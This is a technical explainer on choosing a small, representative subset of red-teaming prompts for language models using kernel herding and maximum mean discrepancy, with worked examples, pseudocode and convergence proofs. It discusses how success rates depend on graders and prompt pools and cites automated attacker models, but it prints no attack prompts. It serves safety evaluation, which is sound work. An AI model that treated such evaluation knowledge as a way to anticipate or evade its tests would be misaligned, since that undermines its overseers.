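# Kernel herding and maximum mean discrepancy for choosing red-teaming prompts

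## What is prompt selection for red-teaming supposed to achieve?

Red-teaming a language model means sending it prompts meant to draw out harmful or other unwanted replies, so that its developers learn of failures before users or attackers do. The prompts may come from human testers, logs of real use, public datasets, or another language model that writes thousands of them. Running and grading them all takes time and money, so testers often keep only a small subset. Prompt selection is the choice of that subset. One method is kernel herding, a greedy procedure that builds a small set whose average features match those of the whole collection. It reduces the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that measures the gap between those averages. Researchers developed both tools for purposes other than safety testing, and whether they suit red-teaming depends on what the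 testers want to learn.

### A pool of 100,000 prompts and a budget for 500

A team might have 100,000 candidate prompts (its prompt pool) but be able to run and grade only 500. Ratios like this are common. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, started from two datasets with over 200,000 English and Chinese prompts between them. It sorted the prompts into 20 groups by language and risk category, then drew 1% of each group at random, for a total of 1,993. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used text pools of 63,000 to one million inputs and, in one experiment, a limit of 20,000 queries. Even a short list can be too long if each item needs many attempts. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) cut 278 harmful behaviours to 50 because the full list would have taken several days of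 continuous GPU time per experimental condition.

Before running any prompts, the team has only their text. It can turn each prompt into an embedding, a vector computed by a separate model that takes much less compute to run, so that similar prompts are close together. Two requests for a phishing email would be near each other, and a question about sourdough would be far from both. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used embeddings of 384 numbers each.

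An embedding captures roughly what a prompt is about, but this doesn't determine whether the tested model will fail on it. Surface features of a prompt predict failure only loosely. Lee and colleagues scored the prompts in four pools for offensiveness, then scored a chatbot's replies. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.46.

After the model replies, a grader has to judge the reply. The grader may be a person, a trained classifier, or a second language model with written instructions. Its verdicts define the failure indicator:

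$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the grader counts the reply to prompt } x \text{ as a failure} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*DiveR-CT* (2024), a method for automated red-teaming, defines its target as the set of all prompts for which an indicator function equals 1. A threshold on a safety classifier's score typically determines the function's value.

The definition leaves two choices open. Language models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt can produce the unwanted behaviour on one run and not on the next. The underlying quantity is an elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and testers have to decide how to turn it into a yes or no. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) drew five replies per prompt from a stand-in model and counted the prompt as a success only if all five were harmful. Counting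 a prompt as a success if any one reply was harmful would give a different $f$.

The other choice is the grader, which can change the measured failure rate substantially. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight common graders on identical outputs from two models under one attack. The lowest and highest shares of replies counted as harmful, 1.9% and 7.7%, came from the same 520 replies by one model. Human labels put that model at 5.0%. Across both models, all eight graders classed 918 of the 1,040 replies as not harmful and 10 as harmful. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the human annotator had marked as successful attacks. For a team with 500 graded prompts, the same range would mean about 10 failures under one grader and nearly 40 under another, with no change to the selection rule.

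Red-teaming papers usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader counts as successful. Wan and colleagues found it in 66 of the 76 papers they reviewed. The rate is an average of $f$ over whatever prompts the testers happened to send, so it depends on the prompts as much as on the model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), half a million machine-written questions drew offensive replies from a chatbot 3.7% of the time. An attacking model trained against the same chatbot got above 40% by repeating one approach that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

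### Three goals, three formulas

**The average.** Let $p$ be the target distribution, the distribution of inputs that the selected set is meant to match. It might be the pool with every prompt weighted equally, or logged use. The failure rate under $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x).$$

With equal weights, this is the share of the 100,000 prompts that would fail if the team ran them all. The team estimates it by the share of its 500 test prompts that fail. A good test set makes that estimate accurate, so a set with too many failures is as bad as one with too few.

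**Discovery of a rare failure.** Let $R$ be a region of the pool with very little weight, say a cluster of 40 oddly phrased prompts on which the model fails badly. The test set $S$ succeeds if it contains at least one failing prompt from that region:

$$\max_{x \in S \cap R} f(x) = 1.$$

Forty prompts are 0.04% of the pool. A random draw of 500 contains 0.2 of them on average and has about an 18% chance of containing any. The whole cluster adds 0.04 percentage points to the failure rate, so the team could estimate that rate to within a tenth of a percentage point without learning that the cluster exists. The stated purpose of much red-teaming is to discover failures. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) opens with the discovery of rare model failures, and Lee and colleagues aim to find as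 many different failures as the query budget allows.

**The worst case under attack.** Let $\mathcal{X}$ be everything an attacker could send, in any language, at any length, with any disguise. The quantity of interest is

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x).$$

The maximum over $\mathcal{X}$ doesn't depend on the distribution $p$, since an attacker picks whatever works. The pool matters only as a tiny part of $\mathcal{X}$. Since $S$ lies inside $\mathcal{X}$, the maximum over $S$ is only a lower bound on the maximum over $\mathcal{X}$. One failing prompt proves that the model can fail, but 500 passes leave the maximum over $\mathcal{X}$ unknown. With a yes-or-no indicator, this maximum is often 1, which is uninformative, so testers may prefer to replace $f$ with a graded harm score and ask how bad the worst reply is.

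An example with invented numbers shows how the goals differ. A grader rates each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful), and $f(x) = 1$ if the rating is 3 or higher. In the pool, 2,000 prompts fail, including the cluster of 40. The team compares two test sets of 500 prompts. Set A has about the same mix of prompts as the pool, while set B draws more heavily on the pool's sparse regions.

| Goal | True answer | Set A | Set B | Better set |
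|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 2.0% | 2.0% (10 failures) | 6.0% (30 failures) | A |
| Failures found in the rare cluster | 40 exist | 0 | 3 | B |
| Worst harm rating | 5, on a prompt outside the pool | 4 | 3 | A is nearer, both too low |

Set B's 6% is off by a factor of three as an estimate of the model's failure rate. Set A misses the cluster completely, so it can't be trusted to find the serious problems. No choice of 500 prompts could have given the correct value in the last row, because the prompt that scores 5 was never in the pool.

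Hu and colleagues score red-teaming prompts separately for coverage of risk categories, diversity of topics, and fidelity, meaning closeness to what real users type. They suggest prioritizing coverage when the aim is to discover risks, and fidelity when the aim is to estimate a realistic violation rate for a product with live traffic. They write that improving one score often lowers another when computing resources are fixed.

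Software testing has more direct evidence. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) compared 13 selection strategies on 17 fine-tuned models that classify program code. They call accuracy estimation and failure discovery "complementary but often conflicting". Signals of the model's uncertainty worked well for finding failures early, while signals from its internal representation of the input were more robust for estimating accuracy. An embedding is closer to an internal representation than to an uncertainty signal, which mildly suggests that herding is better suited to estimating averages. But these were classification tasks with known correct labels, and the results varied a lot between tasks and models. Some of the statistical sampling strategies also did not systematically trade one goal against the other, so the conflict is a tendency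 that careful design can sometimes reduce.

### Comparing 500 prompts with 100,000

To build a set like Set A deliberately, the team needs to measure how closely 500 prompts resemble 100,000. Matching category counts is a start, but prompts within one category can differ widely, and kernels allow a finer comparison.

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns their similarity. A typical kernel for embeddings returns 1 for two identical prompts and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the embeddings are points on a map, the kernel places a small smooth mound over each of the 100,000 points in the pool. The average of these mounds is a surface that is high where the pool is crowded and low where it is sparse. This surface is called the pool's mean embedding, but it is an average of kernel features and keeps far more information than the average of the embedding vectors would.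 The 500 chosen prompts have their own mean embedding, and the MMD measures the distance between the two.

If the gap is small, the chosen prompts are spread over the map in much the same way as the pool. Any quantity that varies smoothly over the map will then have nearly the same average over the 500 chosen prompts as over the pool of 100,000. If the failure indicator varies smoothly, the small set gives a good estimate of the failure rate. The comparison doesn't use the model's replies, so the team can select all the prompts before running any of them. However, the selection favours whatever is common in the pool, whether or not it is harmful.

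The target can be the pool itself or another collection, such as a log of real conversations or a short list of known attacks. If it is another collection, the pool only supplies the prompts to choose from. The small set will reproduce the average of whichever target is chosen.

### What researchers have used it for

Kernel herding began as a way to summarise samples. In *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*, Chen, Welling and Smola (2012) were thinking of Bayesian statistics, where an algorithm may produce a huge number of plausible parameter settings (posterior samples) and a prediction should average over all of them. Herding picks a few whose average comes close to that of the full collection. In one experiment, they drew 100,000 random points and herded a much smaller set that estimated several averages about as accurately. They also noted a consequence for active learning, which involves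 choosing which unlabelled examples to send to human annotators. Later work on active learning uses the word "herding" somewhat differently. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) builds on a method that rewards covering the pool rather than matching its proportions.

More recently, researchers have used the same idea to choose training data for language models. In *ICLHerd*, Wen and Mou (2026) start from about 5.8 million candidate examples and select a subset whose distribution is close to that of a small development set, rather than that of the full pool. The development set is a sample of the skills they want the model to acquire. *CRUMB* (2026) applies MMD herding to models that predict from tables of data, choosing which training rows to show the model as context. On average, herded rows gave better predictions than the nearest rows.

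Choosing test examples is the use closest to the team's problem. *Model predictivity assessment* (2022) includes kernel herding among its methods for choosing points on which to test a predictive model. Xu, Yu and Sra (2019), in *Towards Efficient Evaluation of Risk via Herding*, used it to estimate a classifier's error rate on 3,000 images of handwritten digits by labelling at most 100 of them. Herding beat random choice there, and a classifier's error indicator is the same kind of function as $f$. But herding did worse than random choice on artificial data spread evenly over 30 dimensions, which is a concern for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. It did better than random choice again when half of the 30 dimensions were empty, so its advantage in red-teaming would depend largely on how small a part of the embedding space real prompts occupy.

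Very little red-teaming work uses kernel herding or maximum mean discrepancy to choose prompts. Selecting prompts from a pool is fairly common, but usually by other criteria. Lee and colleagues' method is similar in that it uses embeddings and a kernel, but it picks each batch of prompts based on the model's earlier replies. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) ranks candidate prompts by how many development models each one breaks.

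Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues published the only comparison that includes herding. They tried ten rules for choosing 50 behaviours from 278 in HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, and scored each rule by the similarity between a behaviour and its nearest chosen representative. Herding averaged 0.596, random choice 0.566, and facility location, the rule they adopted, 0.629. For the worst-represented behaviour, the figures were 0.226, 0.227 and 0.246 respectively, so herding did no better than random choice on that measure. Facility location directly maximises the average similarity used for scoring, while herding has a different objective, so herding's lower average is expected. The scores also measure only similarity between behaviours, not attack results. They ran their attacks only on the facility-location subset, so the comparison doesn't show whether a herded subset would have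 exposed more or fewer failures, or given a better estimate of the failure rate.

No published study appears to have tested red-teaming prompts chosen by kernel herding on a language model and measured how well they served any of the three goals. The case for the method rests on theory and on evidence from related tasks. That evidence includes the classifier experiments and attempts to shrink ordinary benchmarks using embeddings, such as *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) and *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026). The benchmark studies try to preserve models' scores or rankings on the full benchmark, so they provide evidence about averages but largely don't test rare failures or determined attackers.

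## How does kernel herding pick a small representative set?

Kernel herding builds a test set one prompt at a time. At each step, it scores every candidate by its average similarity to the target, minus a penalty for its similarity to the prompts already in the set, and adds the candidate with the highest score. This rule follows from the definition of the maximum mean discrepancy.

### From similarities to a distance between sets

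A kernel $k(x, x')$ has to be symmetric and positive semi-definite. The second condition means that for any prompts $x_1, \dots, x_r$ and any real numbers $c_1, \dots, c_r$,

$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \ge 0.$$

The condition guarantees that the similarity is an inner product, $k(x,x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle$, for some list of features $\phi(x)$. The list can be infinitely long, but it never has to be written out because every calculation below uses only values of $k$. A common choice for embeddings $u$ and $u'$ is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|u-u'\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two prompts at distance $\sigma$ have similarity 0.61, and two at distance $3\sigma$ have similarity 0.01.

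Every kernel defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The space contains all weighted sums of kernel mounds, $f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, k(x_i, x)$, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a weighted sum is $\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i,x_j)$. For a Gaussian kernel, functions that change gradually have small norms, and functions that change sharply over short distances have large ones. The features of a prompt $x$ are its mound, $k(x,\cdot)$, and the inner product of that mound with $f$ is $f(x)$.

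The mean embedding of a distribution $p$ is the average mound, $\mu_p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[k(x,\cdot)]$. Its inner product with $f$ is the average $\mathbb{E}_p[f]$, so this one point in the RKHS determines the average of every function in the space. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, used the distance between two such points to test whether two samples come from different distributions. They define the MMD as the largest gap between averages over all functions of norm at most 1, which is the same as that distance:

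$$\mathrm{MMD}(p,q) = \sup_{\|f\| \le 1} \big|\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \mathbb{E}_q[f]\big| = \|\mu_p - \mu_q\|.$$

For any $f$ in the RKHS, the error in its average is therefore at most $\|f\|$ times the MMD. A team can't compute the failure indicator's norm in advance, because the indicator depends on the model's replies.

Take a pool $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a selection $x_1, \dots, x_T$. Expanding the squared distance gives three terms:

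$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j)}_{\text{pool with pool}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{2}{nT}\sum_{i,t} k(y_i,x_t)}_{\text{pool with selection}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s,t} k(x_s,x_t)}_{\text{selection with selection}}.$$

The first term is fixed once the team has a pool. The second lowers the MMD when the selected prompts resemble much of the pool. The third raises it when the selected prompts resemble one another, so 500 near-copies of the most typical prompt would score badly.

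With some kernels, the MMD can be zero even when two distributions differ. If the kernel is the plain inner product of embeddings, the MMD compares only the mean vectors. For example, if half the pool is at −1 on some axis and half is at +1, a selection entirely at 0 has an MMD of zero. With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. These are distributions of embeddings, so if the embedding model gives two prompts the same vector, no kernel on those vectors can distinguish them.

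Even with a characteristic kernel, herding can choose a useful set only if the bandwidth $\sigma$ is neither too small nor too large. If $\sigma$ is so small that each prompt resembles only itself, any 500 distinct prompts from 100,000 have the same squared MMD, $1/500 - 1/100{,}000$, and the selection is arbitrary. If $\sigma$ is so large that all similarities are close to 1, every selection has an MMD near zero.

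### From Welling's herding to the kernel rule

Max Welling introduced herding in 2009 for a different job, learning Markov random fields. These are models of many interacting variables whose probabilities are often too expensive to compute. Bach, Lacoste-Julien and Obozinski (2012), in *On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms*, describe the usual route as two steps: fit the model's parameters, then draw samples from the fitted model to answer questions. Herding skips the fitting. It directly produces a sequence of artificial samples whose average features approach those of the data, using a weight vector $w$:

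$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \langle w_t, \phi(x) \rangle, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \mu_p - \phi(x_{t+1}).$$

The vector $w$ works like a running balance. Each round adds the target's average features and subtracts the features of the latest pick. Suppose 10% of the target has the feature "mentions medication". The balance for that feature grows by 0.1 in each round that picks a prompt without it and drops by 0.9 in each round that picks a prompt with it. As the balance grows, a medication prompt becomes more likely to be picked, so over time about one pick in ten mentions medication.

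Welling's version used a finite list of features. Chen and colleagues, who first presented kernel herding at a conference in 2010, point out that a finite list can't control a continuous space, and that the samples then show strange artefacts. They replaced the list with a kernel, which can stand for infinitely many features. The first step is to add up the updates:

$$w_T = w_0 + T\mu_p - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi(x_t).$$

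Setting $w_0 = \mu_p$ and taking the inner product with $\phi(x)$ turns every term into a kernel value. Dividing by $T+1$ doesn't change which $x$ comes first, and the result is the herding rule:

$$x_{T+1} = \arg\max_x \left[\, a(x) - \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} k(x, x_t) \right], \qquad a(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}[k(x,x')].$$

Here $a(x)$ is the mean similarity of $x$ to the target. The weight vector has disappeared, and the rule depends only on similarities.

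The same rule comes out of the MMD directly. Add a candidate $x$ to $T$ existing picks and write out the squared MMD of the enlarged set. The terms that depend on $x$ are

$$-\frac{2}{T+1}\left[\,a(x) - \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} k(x,x_t)\right] + \frac{k(x,x)}{(T+1)^2}.$$

The bracketed term is the herding score. If $k(x,x)$ is the same for every prompt, as it is for the Gaussian kernel, adding the prompt with the highest score gives the smallest MMD. The factor $1/(T+1)$ appears because the enlarged set has $T+1$ members. As Chen and colleagues stress, each pick is the best given the earlier ones, but the whole set may not be the best possible of its size.

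### The procedure for a finite pool

When the pool is also the target, the whole algorithm fits in a few lines:

```
input: pool y[1..n], kernel k, number of picks m

for i = 1..n:
    a[i] = average of k(y[i], y[j]) over all j
    s[i] = 0

for T = 0..m-1:
    c = the index i with the largest a[i] - s[i]/(T+1)
    add y[c] to the selection
    for i = 1..n:
        s[i] = s[i] + k(y[i], y[c])

return the selection, in order
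```

The list `a` never changes, while `s` adds up each prompt's similarity to the picks so far. To match another target, such as a log of real conversations, the team computes `a` by averaging over that target instead of the pool.

The first loop takes the most computation. For 100,000 prompts, it needs $n^2$, or 10 billion, kernel evaluations, while the 500 picks add only $mn$, or 50 million. With embeddings of 384 numbers, the first loop requires about four trillion multiplications, which one modern GPU can handle easily. The program can compute the similarities in blocks and discard each block after averaging, so it doesn't need to store the full table, which would take 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. It has to keep only the embeddings, about 150 megabytes, and two lists of 100,000 numbers.

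Published operation counts for herding are often lower because they leave out the first loop. *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Pronzato, 2022) gives a count proportional to $mn$, assuming that $a(x)$ is easy to compute. That assumption holds for some textbook distributions with known formulas, but a pool of prompts has no such formula.

For much larger pools, the team can estimate `a` from a random sample of the pool, which adds some noise to every score. It can also use random Fourier features, which replace the kernel with an inner product of short explicit vectors. The pool's mean embedding is then a single vector, and computing `a` takes one pass instead of $n^2$ comparisons. *Super-Sampling with a Reservoir* describes a related method that uses random Fourier features to select a subset by MMD in a single pass through a data stream,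 which would suit logs too large to hold in memory.

The order of the picks is also useful, because the first 100 of 500 herded prompts are the same set that herding would have produced if run for only 100 picks. A team that doesn't know how many replies it can grade can work down the list and stop anywhere.

### Ten prompts by hand

Suppose a pool has ten prompts. Eight are requests for phishing emails (cluster A) and two are questions about poisons (cluster B). Similarity is 1 between prompts in the same cluster and 0 between prompts in different clusters. Each A prompt therefore has a mean similarity of 0.8 to the pool, and each B prompt has 0.2.

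| Pick | Set before the pick | Score of an A prompt | Score of a B prompt | Choice | MMD after the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 0.8 | 0.2 | A | 0.283 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 − 1/2 = 0.300 | 0.2 − 0/2 = 0.200 | A | 0.283 |
| 3 | A, A | 0.8 − 2/3 = 0.133 | 0.2 − 0/3 = 0.200 | B | 0.189 |
| 4 | A, A, B | 0.8 − 2/4 = 0.300 | 0.2 − 1/4 = −0.050 | A | 0.071 |
| 5 | A, A, B, A | 0.8 − 3/5 = 0.200 | 0.2 − 1/5 = 0.000 | A | 0 |

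Herding picks a second A prompt because a set of one A and one B would over-represent poisons by more than a set of two A's would under-represent them. By the third pick, the deduction for A has grown to 2/3, so B scores higher.

The MMD values come from the three-term formula. The pool-with-pool term is $(8^2 + 2^2)/100 = 0.68$ after every pick. After the third pick, the average similarity between pool and selection is $(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6$, and the selection-with-selection term is $(2^2 + 1^2)/9 = 0.556$. The squared MMD is $0.68 - 2 \times 0.6 + 0.556 = 0.036$, so the MMD is 0.189.

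If the tested model fails on both poison prompts and on nothing else, its true failure rate is 20%. The estimates after each of the five picks are 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% and 20%. The estimate equals the true rate at the fifth pick, when the set has the same 4-to-1 mix as the pool.

Adding more prompts doesn't always lower the MMD. The sixth and seventh picks are both A, and the MMD rises to 0.047 and then 0.081. It returns to zero only at the tenth pick. In a pool with thousands of distinct prompts the changes are much less regular, but a team can track the MMD after each pick with almost no extra computation and avoid stopping when it is temporarily high.

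Five prompts can match all ten perfectly because the toy kernel isn't characteristic. It treats all eight phishing prompts as the same. Suppose the model fails on just one of them and on neither poison prompt, so the true failure rate is 10%. The estimate is 20% if the four distinct phishing prompts in the set include the failing one, and 0% otherwise. Both estimates are wrong even though the MMD is zero, because failure varies within a cluster of prompts that the kernel can't distinguish.

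### What Chen and colleagues found

Chen and colleagues first tested herding on distributions whose mean similarities they could calculate exactly. In two dimensions, they used a mixture of 20 Gaussian bumps and compared 20 herded points with 20 random ones. The random points crowded some bumps and missed others, while the herded points spread out in proportion. In five dimensions, with 100 bumps, they estimated the averages of four functions: the first three powers of the coordinates, and the sine of a point's distance from the origin. Herding had a much smaller error than random sampling on all four at equal set sizes.

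Those experiments searched the whole continuous space for each new point. A team choosing from a pool of prompts can't do this, since an arbitrary point in embedding space usually doesn't correspond to any prompt the team could send. The test on posterior samples is a closer comparison because herding had to choose from a fixed list.

For that test they fitted a spam filter to 3,000 emails, each described by 57 numbers, and drew 100,000 plausible settings of its parameters. They then used herding with a Gaussian kernel to pick a few of those settings, and checked how well the few reproduced the average prediction of all 100,000 on 1,601 other emails.

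About 7,000 herded settings, 93% fewer than the full list of 100,000, were enough for the error from herding to fall below the estimated error of the full list. Measured against a much larger reference list of 2.5 million, the herded set stopped improving at about 3,000 settings, 97% fewer than the 100,000. In the classification task, about 20 herded settings matched the accuracy of the full list, compared with about 200 random ones.

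The same levelling-off applies to prompt selection, because a herded set can't represent real use more accurately than its pool does. The experiments also favoured herding because the averaged quantities changed smoothly with the inputs, whereas changing one word in a prompt can change whether a model refuses to answer.

### Changes that keep equal weights

The rule as written can pick the same prompt twice, and Pronzato notes that this can happen even in consecutive rounds. Running a prompt again gives a second sampled reply, and so some information about the elicitation probability, but it takes a place that another prompt could have had. Shao, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Semi-Supervised Learning via Representative and Diverse Sample Selection*, exclude earlier picks from the search, which changes one line of the pseudocode and requires no more computation. They needed distinct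 images for people to label, and a team with a fixed number of prompts to grade likewise needs distinct prompts.

They also multiply the mean similarity by a number $\alpha \le 1$. At $\alpha = 1$, the rule picks a set to match the pool's average. Lower values weaken the preference for crowded regions and make the set more diverse, so the set is no longer meant to reproduce that average.

Another adjustment matters when $k(x,x)$ differs between prompts, as it does for the plain inner product of embeddings with different lengths. Prompts with long vectors then get high herding scores partly because of their length. Direct greedy minimisation of the MMD corrects for this by subtracting $k(x,x)/(2(T+1))$ from the score. According to Pronzato, it takes the same order of computation as herding, so there is little reason not to use it. Scaling all embeddings to length 1 also removes the problem,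 and the two rules then choose the same prompts.

The definition of "kernel herding" varies slightly between papers. Chen and colleagues started from $w_0 = \mu_p$. Starting from $w_0 = 0$ changes the factor $1/(T+1)$ to $1/T$, which gives the version Pronzato analyses. In the ten-prompt pool, this version picks A, B, A, A, A if the first pick is again an A. The early B raises the MMD from 0.283 to 0.424 before it falls to 0.189, 0.071 and 0. Bach and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between the two starting points in their experiments. For a very small test set, the version with $1/(T+1)$ seems safer because it makes the best available choice at each step.

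### Fewer prompts with unequal weights

Bach and colleagues showed that herding is a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, also called the conditional gradient method, which dates from 1956. The method minimises a smooth convex function over a convex region by moving repeatedly towards one of the region's corners. Here each corner is the feature vector of a single prompt, and the function is half the squared distance to the target's mean embedding. If $g_t$ is the current average and $x_{t+1}$ the new pick, the step is

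$$g_{t+1} = (1-\rho_t)\, g_t + \rho_t\, \phi(x_{t+1}).$$

A step size of $\rho_t = 1/(t+1)$ gives every pick the same weight, and this is ordinary herding. Line search instead chooses the step that brings $g_{t+1}$ as close to the target as possible:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\langle g_t - \mu_p,\; g_t - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rangle}{\|\phi(x_{t+1}) - g_t\|^2}.$$

In the ten-prompt pool, line search brings the MMD to zero in two picks. It starts with an A, then moves towards a B with $\rho = 0.2$, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The team would grade two prompts instead of five and estimate the failure rate as 0.8 times the A result plus 0.2 times the B result.

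The saving depends heavily on the kernel. One reply to one phishing prompt now accounts for 80% of the estimate, whereas the equal-weight set spread that share over four prompts. If the cluster is less uniform than the kernel implies, or if the model's replies vary from run to run, two weighted prompts give an unreliable estimate of the failure rate. Line search isn't reliably better at reducing MMD either. Taking the best step each time doesn't always produce the best set after many steps, and in Pronzato's numerical comparison line search sometimes did worse than equal weights.

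The minimum-norm-point variant re-optimises the weights of all earlier picks at every step, keeping each weight non-negative and their sum equal to 1. Each step takes more computation, but the method reaches a given MMD with fewer picks.

Huszár and Duvenaud (2012), in *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature*, dropped the restrictions on the weights. Bayesian quadrature is a method for estimating an average from a few function values. It starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible functions $f$ in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. After observing $f$ at the chosen points, it computes the expected average. The result is a weighted sum with weights

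$$w = K^{-1} z, \qquad K_{st} = k(x_s,x_t), \qquad z_t = a(x_t).$$

"Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature" proves that the remaining variance of the Bayesian quadrature estimate equals the squared MMD of the weighted set. No other weights on the same points give a smaller MMD. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, 8 weighted points reached the same MMD as 20 herded points with equal weights.

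Optimal weights can be awkward to interpret as parts of a failure rate because they needn't add up to 1 and some can be negative. Huszár and Duvenaud show a set of 100 in which several weights were negative and the total was 0.93. A failure on a prompt with a negative weight would lower the estimated failure rate. The total falls short of 1 because of the starting assumption that $f$ averages zero. After one pick from the ten-prompt pool, the optimal weight on the A prompt is 0.8, and this in effect counts the unsampled cluster as having no failures. Pronzato gives a formula for weights that must sum to 1, but they can still be negative.

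Sequential Bayesian quadrature also uses these weights during selection, picking each new point to minimise the optimally weighted MMD. The number of operations grows with $m^2 n$ instead of $mn$. Selecting 500 prompts from 100,000 takes about 25 billion operations, well below the trillions needed for the initial averages. A simpler option is to herd 500 prompts in the ordinary way, then compute optimal weights by solving one linear system with 500 unknowns. The team can then report both the unweighted share of failures and the weighted estimate. A large gap between them would be a reason to distrust the kernel.

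Unequal weights make the most sense when grading is very expensive, the average is the only result that matters, and the team has good reason to think failures vary smoothly across the embedding space. If testers also want to read the failures or compare simple counts between models, equal weights are easier to use.

### Kernel thinning

Herding starts with an empty set and adds prompts to it. *Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) introduced kernel thinning, which instead starts with the whole pool and repeatedly halves it. It takes the prompts two at a time and puts one in each half. For each pair, it works out which assignment would leave the two halves closer in MMD, then makes a random choice biased towards that assignment. Two nearly identical prompts end up in opposite halves.

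The procedure then splits each half in two and keeps splitting the results. After seven rounds there are 128 candidate sets, each with 1/128 of the pool. A second stage adds an ordinary subsample to the candidates as a safeguard and keeps the candidate with the smallest MMD to the full pool. It then replaces each prompt in that set, one at a time, with the best alternative in the pool. This step can correct early choices, which herding never revisits.

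*Bilateral Distribution Compression* (2025) notes that kernel thinning returns only points from the original data, so every selected item is a real prompt. However, kernel thinning shrinks the set by repeated halving, which limits the sizes it can produce. Seven halvings of 100,000 prompts leave 781, and eight leave 390. To get exactly 500, the team could first discard 36,000 prompts at random and then halve the remaining 64,000 seven times.

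The original version of kernel thinning takes time proportional to $n^2$, like herding on a finite pool. Chen, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, use a version whose running time grows only slightly faster than $n$. They were simulating large numbers of interacting particles and had to choose a new representative subset at every time step, so a quadratic method would have cancelled the time saved by using a subset. They say that kernel herding works well in experiments but, unlike kernel thinning, has no theoretical guarantee of beating a uniform random subset.

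Kernel thinning is therefore the stronger choice for a very large pool, or for a team that wants a guarantee and can fix the size of its test set in advance. Herding is more convenient if the budget may change, because its output is a ranked list. It also adapts more easily to a target other than the pool. With a change to one line of the calculation, herding can draw prompts from a synthetic pool to match a log of real use, while the halving stage of kernel thinning can only reproduce the mix it starts with.

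## How fast does the selected set approach the target, and under what assumptions?

Chen and colleagues proved that, under one condition, the MMD between the target and a herded set of $T$ prompts falls in proportion to $1/T$. For independent random draws, it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Cutting the MMD by a factor of ten would then take ten times as many herded prompts or a hundred times as many random ones. But Bach and colleagues showed that the condition never holds for a large class of kernels, including the Gaussian kernel on a continuous domain. On a finite pool of prompts the condition can hold, but the resulting bound is too weak to help with a test set of 500.

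### The proof of the fast rate

The proof follows the running balance $w$ from the original herding algorithm. If the balance starts at zero, then after $T$ picks it is $w_T = T\mu_p - \sum_t \phi(x_t)$. Dividing by $T$ gives the difference between the target's mean embedding and the selection's, so

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \frac{\|w_T\|}{T}.$$

The MMD therefore falls as $1/T$ if the length of $w$ stays below some fixed limit. Each pick changes the squared length as follows:

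$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 - 2\,\langle w_t,\ \phi(x_{t+1}) - \mu_p\rangle + \|\phi(x_{t+1}) - \mu_p\|^2.$$

The last term is at most $R^2$, where $R$ is the largest distance between the feature vectors of any two prompts. For a Gaussian kernel, $R$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$. To stop the length from growing, the middle term has to cancel the last one, and the condition is used to ensure that it does.

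Consider the convex hull of the feature vectors, meaning every weighted average of them with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The mean embedding $\mu_p$ is such an average, so it lies somewhere in the hull. Suppose it lies inside with a margin $d$: starting from $\mu_p$, one can move a distance $d$ in any direction that the hull spans without leaving the hull. Moving that far in the direction of $w_t$ raises the inner product with $w_t$ by $d\|w_t\|$. The largest inner product over the whole hull always occurs at a corner, which is the feature vector of a single prompt, and herding picks exactly that prompt. The inner product in the middle term is therefore at least $d\|w_t\|$, and

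$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 \le \|w_t\|^2 - 2d\,\|w_t\| + R^2.$$

Once $\|w_t\|$ exceeds $R^2/(2d)$, the next pick makes it shorter. A single pick can add at most $R$, so the length never passes $R^2/(2d) + R$, and

$$\mathrm{MMD} \le \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{R^2}{2d} + R\right).$$

Bach and colleagues give a slightly looser bound, $2R^2/(dT)$. Both bounds have the margin $d$ in the denominator, so they are large when the margin is small.

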